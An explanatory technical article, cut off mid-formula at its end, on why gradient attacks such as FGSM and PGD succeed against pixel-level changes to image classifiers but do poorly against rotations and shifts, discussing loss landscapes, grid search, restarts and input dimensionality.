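# Loss landscapes under rotation and translation, and their relation to pixel-level adversarial attacks

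## Adversarial inputs, image transformations and loss landscapes

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". A tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixel values can make the network return the wrong label, even though the picture looks the same to a person. A small rotation or a shift of a few pixels can also cause this error.

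To find the worst rotation and shift of an image, an attacker has to choose three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Changing the pixels of a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, involves 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. Brute force can easily search the three settings, but the standard search method follows the gradient, repeatedly stepping in the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reported that this method works well on pixel values but fails on rotations and shifts. Researchers have traced the difference to the shape of the error surface, the number of pixel values, the geometry of high-dimensional space, and the way cameras and software sample images. The difference matters to anyone who tests a classifier,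 because a test that relies on gradients can miss errors that another kind of search would find.

### Adversarial examples and the loss

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) scaled each pixel value to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so that a picture with m values is a point x in an m-dimensional cube. They searched for the smallest change r that would make a model give x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping it inside the cube, and called the resulting pictures "adversarial examples". The term now covers any input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, without changing the input's true label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes the use of such inputs as an "evasion attack", because the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training.

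"Slightly" in that definition ought to mean that the picture looks the same to a person, but nobody has a formula for human perception. Researchers therefore use a measurable substitute, and most choose how much the pixel values have changed.

The attacker also needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, and uses the loss for this. A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

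The attacker wants a wrong label, and high loss is only a proxy for that. For a classifier with ten labels, a loss below ln 2 (0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct label then has more than half of the probability. If the loss is above ln 10 (2.30), the prediction must be wrong, because some other label has a higher probability than the correct one. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine labels.

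The input gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value, where each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which also finds the slopes for the weights during training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. This requires access to the weights, which NIST calls the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, an attacker can only submit images and see the network's outputs.

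### Pixel budgets and gradient attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation:

max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y)

Here L is the loss, w the weights, y the correct label, δ the change to the picture, and S the set of changes the test allows. Adversarial training nests this problem inside a second one, in which the developer looks for weights w that keep the loss low even when the attacker chooses the worst δ. In practice, the developer trains on attacked versions of the training pictures.

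The set S usually takes one of two forms. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. An ℓ2 budget thus permits a large change to a handful of pixels, which an ℓ∞ budget of the same size forbids. The same ε allows very different changes under the two budgets. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 0.031 requires an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 but an ℓ2 budget of about 12.

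Mądry and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs at 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale. The budget has to be small for the definition to hold. They pointed out that an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any picture a uniform grey, so it no longer has a true label for the model to get wrong.

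The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the slope is zero). The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. Each pixel value then contributes its own change multiplied by its slope, so the loss rises most when every value moves by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The step is the same size whether the slope is steep or shallow. Suppose three pixel values have slopes 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.031. The attack adds 0.031 to the first and third values and subtracts it from the second, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.031 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1), or about 0.08.

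A real network's loss curves, so the slopes at x may mislead by the time the picture has moved a full ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is projection, which returns the picture to the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget, projection moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its original back to the limit. A further clip keeps all values between 0 and 1. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a typical setup, with a random starting point inside the budget and 20 steps of ε/4 each. To measure robustness, it runs the attack from three fresh starts per picture and counts the worst result. The method is called descent even though it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

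### Rotating and shifting a picture

A transformation attack moves the picture as a whole. Put the origin at the centre of the image. Engstrom and colleagues rotate by an angle θ and then shift by δu and δv, which takes the pixel at position (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Engstrom and colleagues limit this attack to rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height in each direction. They use black to fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

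The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels. A pixel 100 places from the centre, turned by one degree, moves about 1.75 places. Software gets round this by working backwards: for each pixel of the new picture it computes the point in the old picture from which that pixel should come, and then blends the old pixels around that point. The most common blend is bilinear interpolation. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, wrote it in a form equivalent to this one, for a point (a, b) and old brightness values U(m, n):

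V = sum over all m, n of U(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |a − m|) · max(0, 1 − |b − n|)

Original pixels at least one row or one column away from the point get zero weight, so at most four pixels contribute. If the point lies 0.3 of the way from one column to the next and 0.6 of the way from one row to the next, the four weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to 1.

A gradient attack on angles depends on interpolation. If the software copied the nearest old pixel, the new picture would stay the same under a very small turn and then jump, so the slope of the loss would be zero almost everywhere. With bilinear interpolation, each new pixel's brightness changes smoothly as the sampling point moves between two old pixels. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the angle is then the sum of the entries of the input gradient, taken at the transformed picture, each multiplied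 by the rate at which that pixel changes with the angle. The transformation attack therefore starts from the same kind of list of 150,528 slopes as the pixel attack and combines them into three, one for the angle and one for each direction of translation.

Those three slopes apply only over a short distance. Between two neighbouring pixels, the rate of change is the difference in their brightness, and it changes when the sampling point crosses onto the next pair. Jaderberg and colleagues accordingly call the operation "(sub-)differentiable", because it has kinks at whole-pixel positions, where the software has to choose one of the available slopes. The untransformed image is sampled exactly at these positions. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) criticises bilinear interpolation for being so local. The gradient at one setting reflects how each pixel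 differs from its immediate neighbours, and gives an attacker no direct information about which pixel values a three-pixel shift would bring into place.

An attacker who controls only the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts can also search without gradients. Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values. Engstrom and colleagues use 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, which gives 775 images to check. Worst-of-k samples k combinations at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. Both methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work in the black-box setting. Grid search is infeasible for pixel changes because, even with just two choices per value, a 224-by-224 colour photograph has 2 to the power of 150,528 versions.

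### How far a small shift moves the pixel values

A slight rotation can change pixel values by more than the budget of a pixel attack allows. For example, if a rotation moves a single white pixel on a black background to a neighboring position, one pixel changes from white to black and another from black to white.

Suppose the white pixel has a brightness of 1 and every other pixel has a brightness of 0. Shifting the picture right by a fraction t of a pixel, with bilinear interpolation, lowers the white pixel to 1 − t and raises its right-hand neighbour from 0 to t. Both values change by t, so the ℓ∞ distance from the original is t. A shift of about 1/32 of a pixel therefore uses up the budget of 8/255. After a shift of one whole pixel the distance is 1, the largest possible on this scale, although a person would struggle to notice any difference. A rotation of about 0.016 degrees also moves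 a white pixel by 1/32 of a pixel if it lies at the edge of a 224-by-224 picture, 112 pixels from the centre.

Real photographs have softer contrasts, so a small shift changes their pixel values less. If two neighbouring pixels differ in brightness by c, a shift of t pixels changes the value by about t × c. A picture of clear sky, in which neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.03, could move a whole pixel and stay within budget. But the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, so one sharp edge is enough to exceed the budget. Consistent with this, *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that no test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, stayed within the usual pixel budgets after being scaled, rotated and shifted. Work on transformations therefore tends to judge similarity by how far each pixel has moved, as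 *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) explains.

Transformations that look small usually fall far outside the pixel budget, so the two attacks search almost entirely different sets of images. The pixel attack stays within a tiny box around the original but can move in an enormous number of directions. The transformation attack has only three directions but can move much farther from the original, measured in pixel values. Any explanation of why gradients work for one attack and fail for the other has to account for both the number of directions and the distance.

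### Loss landscapes and local maxima

In work on adversarial attacks, the loss landscape is the loss as a function of the input, with the weights held fixed, and it is high where the model does badly. The term more often refers to the loss as a function of the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted this version, averaged over the training data, in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* to study why some networks train more easily than others. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares the two landscapes, which come from the same function of weights and input and differ only in which one varies. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attack changes the input to increase it, on a landscape that is different for each picture.

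A gradient attack uses only the local slope of the loss surface to increase the loss, so its success depends on the surface's shape. A surface is concave if a straight line between any two points on it never passes above it, as with a single smooth dome. On a concave surface, every local maximum, meaning a point higher than everything near it, is also the highest point overall, so an attack that keeps climbing with suitable step sizes will reach the top. The loss surface of a neural network is not guaranteed to be concave, so an attack can stop at a lower peak. Suppose that, as an image rotates, the loss has a peak of 0.5 at −20 degrees and a higher one of 3 at +12 degrees. A search that starts at −15 degrees may climb to the lower peak and stop there, with the image still correctly classified, while a search that starts at +5 degrees may reach the higher peak, where the model misclassifies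 the image. A search can also stall where the surface is flat, because a slope of zero gives it no direction to follow.

A gradient attack does poorly when most of its searches end at peaks too low to change the label. Non-concavity alone does not cause this. A landscape may have thousands of separate peaks and still be easy to attack if nearly all of them are high enough to change the label.

Plots help distinguish these cases much more for transformations than for pixels. A plot of the loss against angle and horizontal shift covers two of the three parameters, omitting only vertical shift. A plot of the loss over pixel changes covers only two of 150,528 dimensions, and the loss may be rugged all around a slice that looks smooth. Researchers get better evidence about the pixel landscape by running PGD many times from random starting points and comparing the final loss values.

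## The view that transformations give a rough landscape and pixel changes a manageable one

The case for this view comes from two 2017 studies, which share three authors (Aleksander Mądry, Ludwig Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras). Mądry and colleagues found that gradient attacks on pixel values end at about the same loss wherever they start. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient attacks on rotation and shift miss most errors that a simple grid search finds. They attribute this to the shape of the loss, which has many separate peaks in both cases. Under pixel changes the peaks have similar heights, but under transformations many are too low to change the label.

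### Many peaks of similar height under pixel changes

Mądry and colleagues took five test pictures each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. They ran PGD on each picture from 100,000 random starting points within the ℓ∞ budget, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training. For any given picture and network, all the final losses fell within a narrow band.

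The runs ended in different places, though, about as far apart as one would expect two random points within the budget to be. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, and a budget of 8/255, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, while opposite corners of the allowed region are about 3.5 apart. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of end points. It dipped in the middle, so the two points were on separate peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point throughout.

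If the peaks have similar heights, one run should do nearly as well as many, and the accuracy figures are consistent with this. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, a single PGD run of 100 steps left accuracy at 91.8%, and keeping the best of 20 such runs lowered it only to 89.3%. Networks with ordinary training had almost no resistance to PGD, which cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 92.7% to 0.8% within a budget of 8/255. The one-step fast gradient sign method left that network at 27.5%, so the loss must curve a good deal within the budget, but PGD still succeeded.

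The 100,000 restarts are a large number, but they covered only ten pictures. Even so many restarts can miss a peak. If a much higher peak attracted at least one start in 33,000, 100,000 runs would have at most about a 5% chance of missing it, but a peak that attracts fewer starts could easily go unnoticed. Mądry and colleagues concede that such isolated peaks may exist, and argue that other gradient attacks would have trouble finding them too. Their slides on the same work (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*) include the same caveat that much better attacks may exist that first-order methods cannot easily reach.

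PGD also failed in one of their pixel experiments. The MNIST network had been adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, and PGD could not find errors even with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which is enough to change what digit a person would see. An attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD result suggested. PGD probably failed because the network's first layer had learned to compare pixel values with a threshold. Away from the threshold, a small change to a pixel has no effect on the output, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. A pixel landscape can therefore be unmanageable too, depending on the network and the budget.

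In an August 2026 study of PGD runs, Durgule concluded that similar loss curves can hide very different levels of robustness, but compared losses and accuracies from attacks with different budgets. Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 steps for 3,000 pictures per network from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Two networks, adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had mean final losses only 0.05 apart under attacks with a budget of 0.1. Their reported accuracies, 8% and 68%, come from attacks with a budget of 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the accuracies are 73.0% and 75.3%, about as close as the losses.

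Durgule recorded one run per picture, so the data cannot show whether runs from different starting points reach similar loss values. Consistent with the earlier work, the average loss rose and then levelled off within 20 steps, and a network with ordinary training misclassified all 10,000 test pictures under attack.

### Gradient, random and grid search on rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a CIFAR-10 network similar to the one in the pixel experiments, and a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A shift of a tenth of the picture is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. The gradient attack started from one random combination of angle and shifts and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range. Neighbouring angles on the grid of 775 combinations are two degrees apart.

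Accuracy of networks with ordinary training, in per cent:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The gradient attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network for each of its 200 steps. Worst-of-10 needs only ten forward passes in total, yet it found far more errors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and somewhat more on MNIST. The grid search found even more errors but needed 775 forward passes.

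In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) also found that grid search beats gradient search on rotations and shifts. In some experiments they tried 7,500 combinations instead of 775, and accuracy fell only slightly further, so on small pictures the 775-combination grid comes close to the worst case. The ImageNet grid is coarser, with shifts 12 pixels apart, so the true worst-case accuracy there could be well below 31.4%.

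It is hard to explain why, in the table, the gradient attack did no better on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than the single random transformation it started from. The attack could reach far enough, since 200 steps of 0.3 degrees, the size that Yang and colleagues use for the same kind of search, can cover the full 60 degrees. Low peaks could explain the result if nearly every correctly classified starting point were close to a peak too low to change the label. But even a short climb should cause errors on some borderline images, so many runs may have barely climbed at all. A step can overshoot a narrow peak, and with bilinear interpolation the slope may hold for only a fraction of a pixel. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which of these causes was responsible.

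In other cases, the gradient attack did work better than one random transformation. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 14 points more. On a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against pixel attacks, accuracy was 58.3% under one random transformation, 33.2% under the gradient attack, and only 6.0% under a grid search.

### What the loss looks like under rotation and shift

To find out why the gradient attack did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and horizontal shift for a few images from each dataset. The plots show a jagged surface with many low peaks, which suggests an explanation for the failure. However, the accuracy figures cover whole test sets, and a few plots don't prove that the explanation applies to most images.

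The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat regions, where a gradient search has almost no slope to follow. Cross-entropy may be part of the reason. When a network chooses between two labels, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the correct label's score rises relative to the other's, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. If p is 0.9999, this rate is 0.0001, so a rotation can change the scores noticeably while hardly changing the loss.

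A second kind of plot by Engstrom and colleagues shows whether the network classified each of 50 random ImageNet pictures correctly at each angle on the grid, regardless of the loss. The angles where it failed often formed separate groups, with correctly classified angles in between. A network might, for example, recognise a picture at 10 degrees, fail at 12 and succeed again at 14. Testing only the largest rotation, or searching outwards from one angle until the loss stops rising, would therefore miss many errors.

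The share of transformations that cause an error also varies from picture to picture. Most pictures have only a few such transformations on the grid, but for a sizeable minority, 20% or more of the transformations cause an error. This explains much of the gap between worst-of-10 and the grid. If 20% of the transformations cause an error, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding one. If 2% do, the chance is 18%, and if only one of the 775 does, it is about 1%.

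Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because it has lost information. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by putting each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and training new networks on these padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping is not the main cause of the errors. They published black-canvas results for random and grid search but not for the gradient attack, so these results do not show whether cropping adds to the roughness that hinders gradients.

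### The slope along a transformation

Written as a formula, the chain-rule slope of the loss with respect to the angle θ is

dL/dθ = sum over all i of gᵢ · dxᵢ/dθ

Here gᵢ is the slope with respect to pixel value xᵢ. The second factor, the pixel's rate of change, depends on how fast the picture's content moves past that pixel, and on how much the brightness varies along the way. When the picture rotates about its centre, the content at position (u, v) moves with velocity (−v, u) per radian, so its speed equals its distance from the centre. If I is the brightness of the picture at each position, the pixel changes at the rate

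dx/dθ = v · ∂I/∂u − u · ∂I/∂v

For a horizontal shift, the rate is −∂I/∂u, the negative of the change in brightness from one column to the next. A pixel therefore contributes to the slope only if the loss is sensitive to it and an edge or some texture is passing over it. In a rotation, pixels far from the centre also contribute more, because the content there moves faster.

A pixel attack can choose the direction in which each pixel changes, so every pixel can help raise the loss, whereas a transformation changes all the pixels together, and their effects on the loss can cancel out. In the fast gradient sign example, the three pixels have slopes of 0.5, −2 and 0.1. If a shift brightens the first pixel at a rate of 0.4 and the second at 0.1, and leaves the third unchanged, the first two contribute 0.2 and −0.2. The slope along the shift is then zero, even though the loss is sensitive to all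 three pixels.

The cancellation also changes as the picture moves. After a shift of one pixel, each edge lies over new pixels with different slopes. The sum can then change sign, which creates a peak or a dip, even if the slope gᵢ at each pixel stays the same.

### A linear scorer with a rough shift landscape

An invented example with five pixels shows how this can happen without a neural network. Suppose a program multiplies the five pixel values by the weights 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, −1.5 and 0.4 and adds the results to get a score. A positive score counts as correct. The picture is black except for a white middle pixel, so its score is 0.6.

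The attacker may shift the picture by up to two pixels either way. At each whole-pixel shift, the score is the weight at the white pixel's position. Between these shifts, bilinear interpolation splits the white pixel between two positions, so the score changes linearly from one weight to the next. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), any loss above 0.69 means an error.

| Shift in pixels | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
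|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.70 | 0.51 |

The loss has two peaks, one at a shift of −1 and a higher one at +1. A gradient search with small steps that starts between −2 and 0 stops at the lower peak, where the score is 0.2. The model is still correct there, so the attack fails. A search that starts between 0 and +2 reaches the higher peak, where the score is −1.5 and the attack succeeds. With a random starting point, the attack fails half the time. Trying all five whole-pixel shifts always succeeds.

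The same program is easy to attack through its pixel values. The slopes of the score are the weights, which are the same everywhere, so a gradient attack finds the worst change within the budget from any starting point, whether or not pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1. If every value changes by ε in the most harmful direction, the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3.7. The score reaches zero when ε is 0.6 / 3.7, or about 0.16, if black pixels can go below zero. If the values have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can only darken the white pixel and brighten the fourth one, and ε has to be about 0.29.

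The roughness therefore comes from the uneven weights combined with the path the image takes through pixel space as it shifts. Between shifts of 0 and +1, the third pixel darkens as the fourth brightens. Between +1 and +2, the fourth darkens as the fifth brightens. The path changes direction at every whole pixel, and a function that is smooth in pixel space can rise and fall many times along it.

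A single white pixel on black is an extreme case. A broad, soft shape covers several weights at once and averages them, which tends to smooth out the peaks. The example shows that even a simple model can have a rough loss landscape under shifts, but it cannot show how much of the roughness in real networks arises this way.

### Whether the small number of settings is the obstacle

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the low dimension of the problem "seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle". This is plausible, because a search gets stuck only where the loss falls in every direction open to it, which can easily happen with only three settings to change. When a search can change thousands of pixel values, the loss may well rise in some directions even where it falls in others.

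The linear scorer fits this idea. A search over shifts gets stuck at −1, where the second pixel is white and the score is 0.2. From there, an attacker who could also change pixel values would need an ε of only about 0.12 to bring the score down to zero. The loss is as sensitive to individual pixels at that point as anywhere else, but an attacker limited to shifts cannot exploit that sensitivity.

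Engstrom and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and their experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of dimensions, because the two attacks also differ in how far they move the picture and in the shape of the region they search. The conjecture also does not fit all of the evidence. On MNIST, the reported obstacle was flat regions, not getting stuck on low peaks. The 100,000 PGD restarts reached many separate peaks in pixel space, so having thousands of dimensions does not eliminate peaks. The conjecture does not explain why the heights of these peaks are so similar.

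Gradient search can also suit an attack with only a few settings. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker change hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees. Gradient search with five starting points and ten steps per setting found more errors than grid search. It needed about 250 gradient steps per picture, whereas a grid with ten values for each of the five settings has 100,000 combinations.

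This is evidence against the idea that having few settings is enough to make gradient methods fail, but it is weaker evidence about rotations and shifts, because four of the five settings only change colours. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel value, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor. Both follow a straight line through pixel space until values reach 0 or 1, so they avoid the corners that caused the trap in the linear scorer. The rotation moves edges across pixels, but its range is only one third of the range that Engstrom and colleagues allowed.

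### What restarts would change

The 200-step attack started from a single random transformation, whereas worst-of-10 tries ten and takes no gradient steps. A gradient attack that started from the same ten transformations and kept the worst one it found would do at least as well as worst-of-10. It would reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.1% or lower, compared with 62.7% for the single-start attack. Much of the gap between the two attacks in the table therefore comes from the number of starts, and the table does not show how much gradient steps would add to ten random tries.

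How much an attack gains from extra starting points is evidence about the loss landscape. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 19 more PGD runs lowered accuracy against pixel changes by 2.5 points. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, nine more random transformations lowered accuracy by 41 points. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the networks and pictures differ and the random transformations don't use gradient ascent. Still, a difference this large is consistent with the starting point mattering little for pixel changes and a great deal for transformations.

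A good starting point can make gradient steps worthwhile even on a rough landscape. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D graphics to rotate and move 30 objects, such as a fire truck, in front of a virtual camera. They searched over three rotation and three position settings for poses that made a network return a chosen wrong label. Each search began at the best of 300 random poses. They describe the landscape as highly non-convex, but gradient search reached the chosen label in 92% of runs in the median case, compared with 78% for random search.

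The comparison somewhat favours gradient search, because Alcorn and colleagues rendered 18 pictures per step, at slightly different settings, to estimate the slopes, while random search tried only one new pose per step. Noisy slopes can also remove the advantage of gradient search. Only 32% of runs succeeded when the slopes came from a differentiable renderer, a graphics program that can compute them directly. However, this renderer also made lower-quality pictures, and the test conditions were not the same.

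The closest test of restarts comes from October 2026 and gives a less favourable result. In *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Park and Park (2026) took point clouds, which describe 3D objects as sets of points, in unusual orientations. To restore a network's performance, they searched for the rotation at which it was most confident. They were looking for a good pose instead of a bad one, but this is also a search for the highest peak over three rotation settings, and the landscape again has many peaks. Rotating a point cloud only changes the coordinates of its points, so these peaks cannot come from blending pixels.

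Park and Park measured how well the network labelled the parts of each object, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.35 without correction and 0.85 with the best possible rotation. Gradient search from three starting points reached 0.50. In a separate comparison on fewer objects, after 512 evaluations, gradient search reached 0.49 and random search reached 0.52. An evolutionary method, which repeatedly samples new rotations around the best ones so far, reached 0.57. Gradient search reached only 0.53 even with 8,192 evaluations.

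These scores are an imperfect measure of how well each method searches, because the most confident pose is not always the most accurate one. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.51. When random search was extended from 128 to 8,192 evaluations, its score fell from 0.575 to 0.567, although a longer search should find poses with higher confidence. Three starting points are also few for a search over all orientations. Even in the linear scorer, where half of all starts lead to the right peak, three random starts would all miss it one time in eight.

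## The view that many input dimensions make pixel attacks easy

According to this view, a pixel attack succeeds because it can change many values at once, such as all 150,528 in a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Each change has a tiny effect, but the attacker can choose them all to push the network's output the same way, so the total effect can be large. The argument assumes only that the network is roughly linear near the picture, a property called local linearity. It also leads to a formula for how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker controls fewer directions, which can be used to compare pixel attacks with rotations and shifts.

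### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, like the five-pixel scorer. If every pixel value moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

Here n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. A larger picture adds terms to the sum, while the budget ε stays the same.

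Suppose m is 0.001 and ε is 8/255. With 150,528 pixel values, the attack changes the score by about 4.7. Random noise of the same size changes it much less, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If the weights are equal in size and each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change is ε · m · √n, or about 0.012, which is smaller than the attack's by a factor of √n, or about 388.

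This also explains why training on noisy pictures gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked pictures, and one trained with random changes of ±0.25 misclassified 86.2%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because this makes the networks easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is linear within each of many small regions of pixel space, and its slopes change only at the borders between them. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the attack direction, the scores for the ten digits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide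 range of ε.

### Why larger pictures can be more vulnerable

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights usually get smaller as the number of inputs grows. In the formula εmn, the smaller average weight m partly offsets the larger n, so a picture with twice as many pixel values is usually less than twice as vulnerable. Developers usually start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps a neuron's output at about the same scale. The attack then changes the score by about ε · n/√n, which is ε√n. Going from a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, to one with 150,528 values therefore multiplies the effect by 7, rather than by 49 as it would if the weights stayed the same size.

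Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds for a wide class of ReLU networks before training. Their argument uses the first-order estimate of how much an attack raises the loss:

rise in loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q = (|g₁|^q + … + |gₙ|^q)^(1/q)

Here g is the input gradient, and for an ℓp budget, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ budget gives q = 1, so the rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. An ℓ2 budget gives q = 2, so the rise is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

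To test whether this growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute slopes grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened this effect, and enough of it removed the effect, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

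Enlarging a picture by copying its pixels adds no information, so it need not make a classifier more vulnerable. Doubling the width and height turns each pixel into four copies, and a linear model could give each copy a quarter of the original weight, which would keep the sum of the absolute weights the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers, whereas a rival explanation is that high-dimensional geometry itself places errors near most inputs.

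*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raises a related objection, that linear models are not vulnerable at all on some classes of images. Having many input dimensions gives an attacker an opportunity, but the damage they can do depends on the model's weights.

### How close to linear networks are

The evidence for local linearity is strongest at very small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, but they allowed changes of only 0.5% of the pixel range, and 0.08% in their tests of image size. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 3.1%, and at that budget the loss is curved enough that PGD finds far more errors than a one-step attack.

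In its strict form, the linear explanation implies that a picture and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out exact linearity but is less of a problem for approximate linearity, because crossing between regions matters only to the extent that the slopes change.

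The end points of PGD runs are another check on linearity. On an exactly linear landscape with an ℓ∞ budget, every run would end at the same corner of the allowed region. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the runs ended at different points, which would be about 1.4 apart in ℓ2 distance for a CIFAR-10 picture. If every pixel value had reached its limit, two runs this far apart would agree on about five values in six. Two random corners would agree on only half and lie about 2.5 apart.

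The landscape could therefore be linear enough to determine the best direction in which to change most pixel values, with the runs disagreeing mainly where the slope is small. Such disagreements would hardly affect the loss, which would help explain why the peaks have such similar heights. However, the distances alone do not show which pixel values the runs disagreed on.

### A formula for attackers with fewer directions

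In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can change a picture only along d of its n directions. They derived a formula for a linear classifier and tested it on real networks.

Suppose the classifier has a score f(x) = w · x + b and chooses between two labels by the score's sign. To change the label, the attacker has to move the score by |f(x)|. Now let the attacker control only d randomly chosen pixel values. With an ℓp budget of ε, the largest possible change in the score is

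ε · (sum of |wᵢ|^q over the d chosen values)^(1/q)

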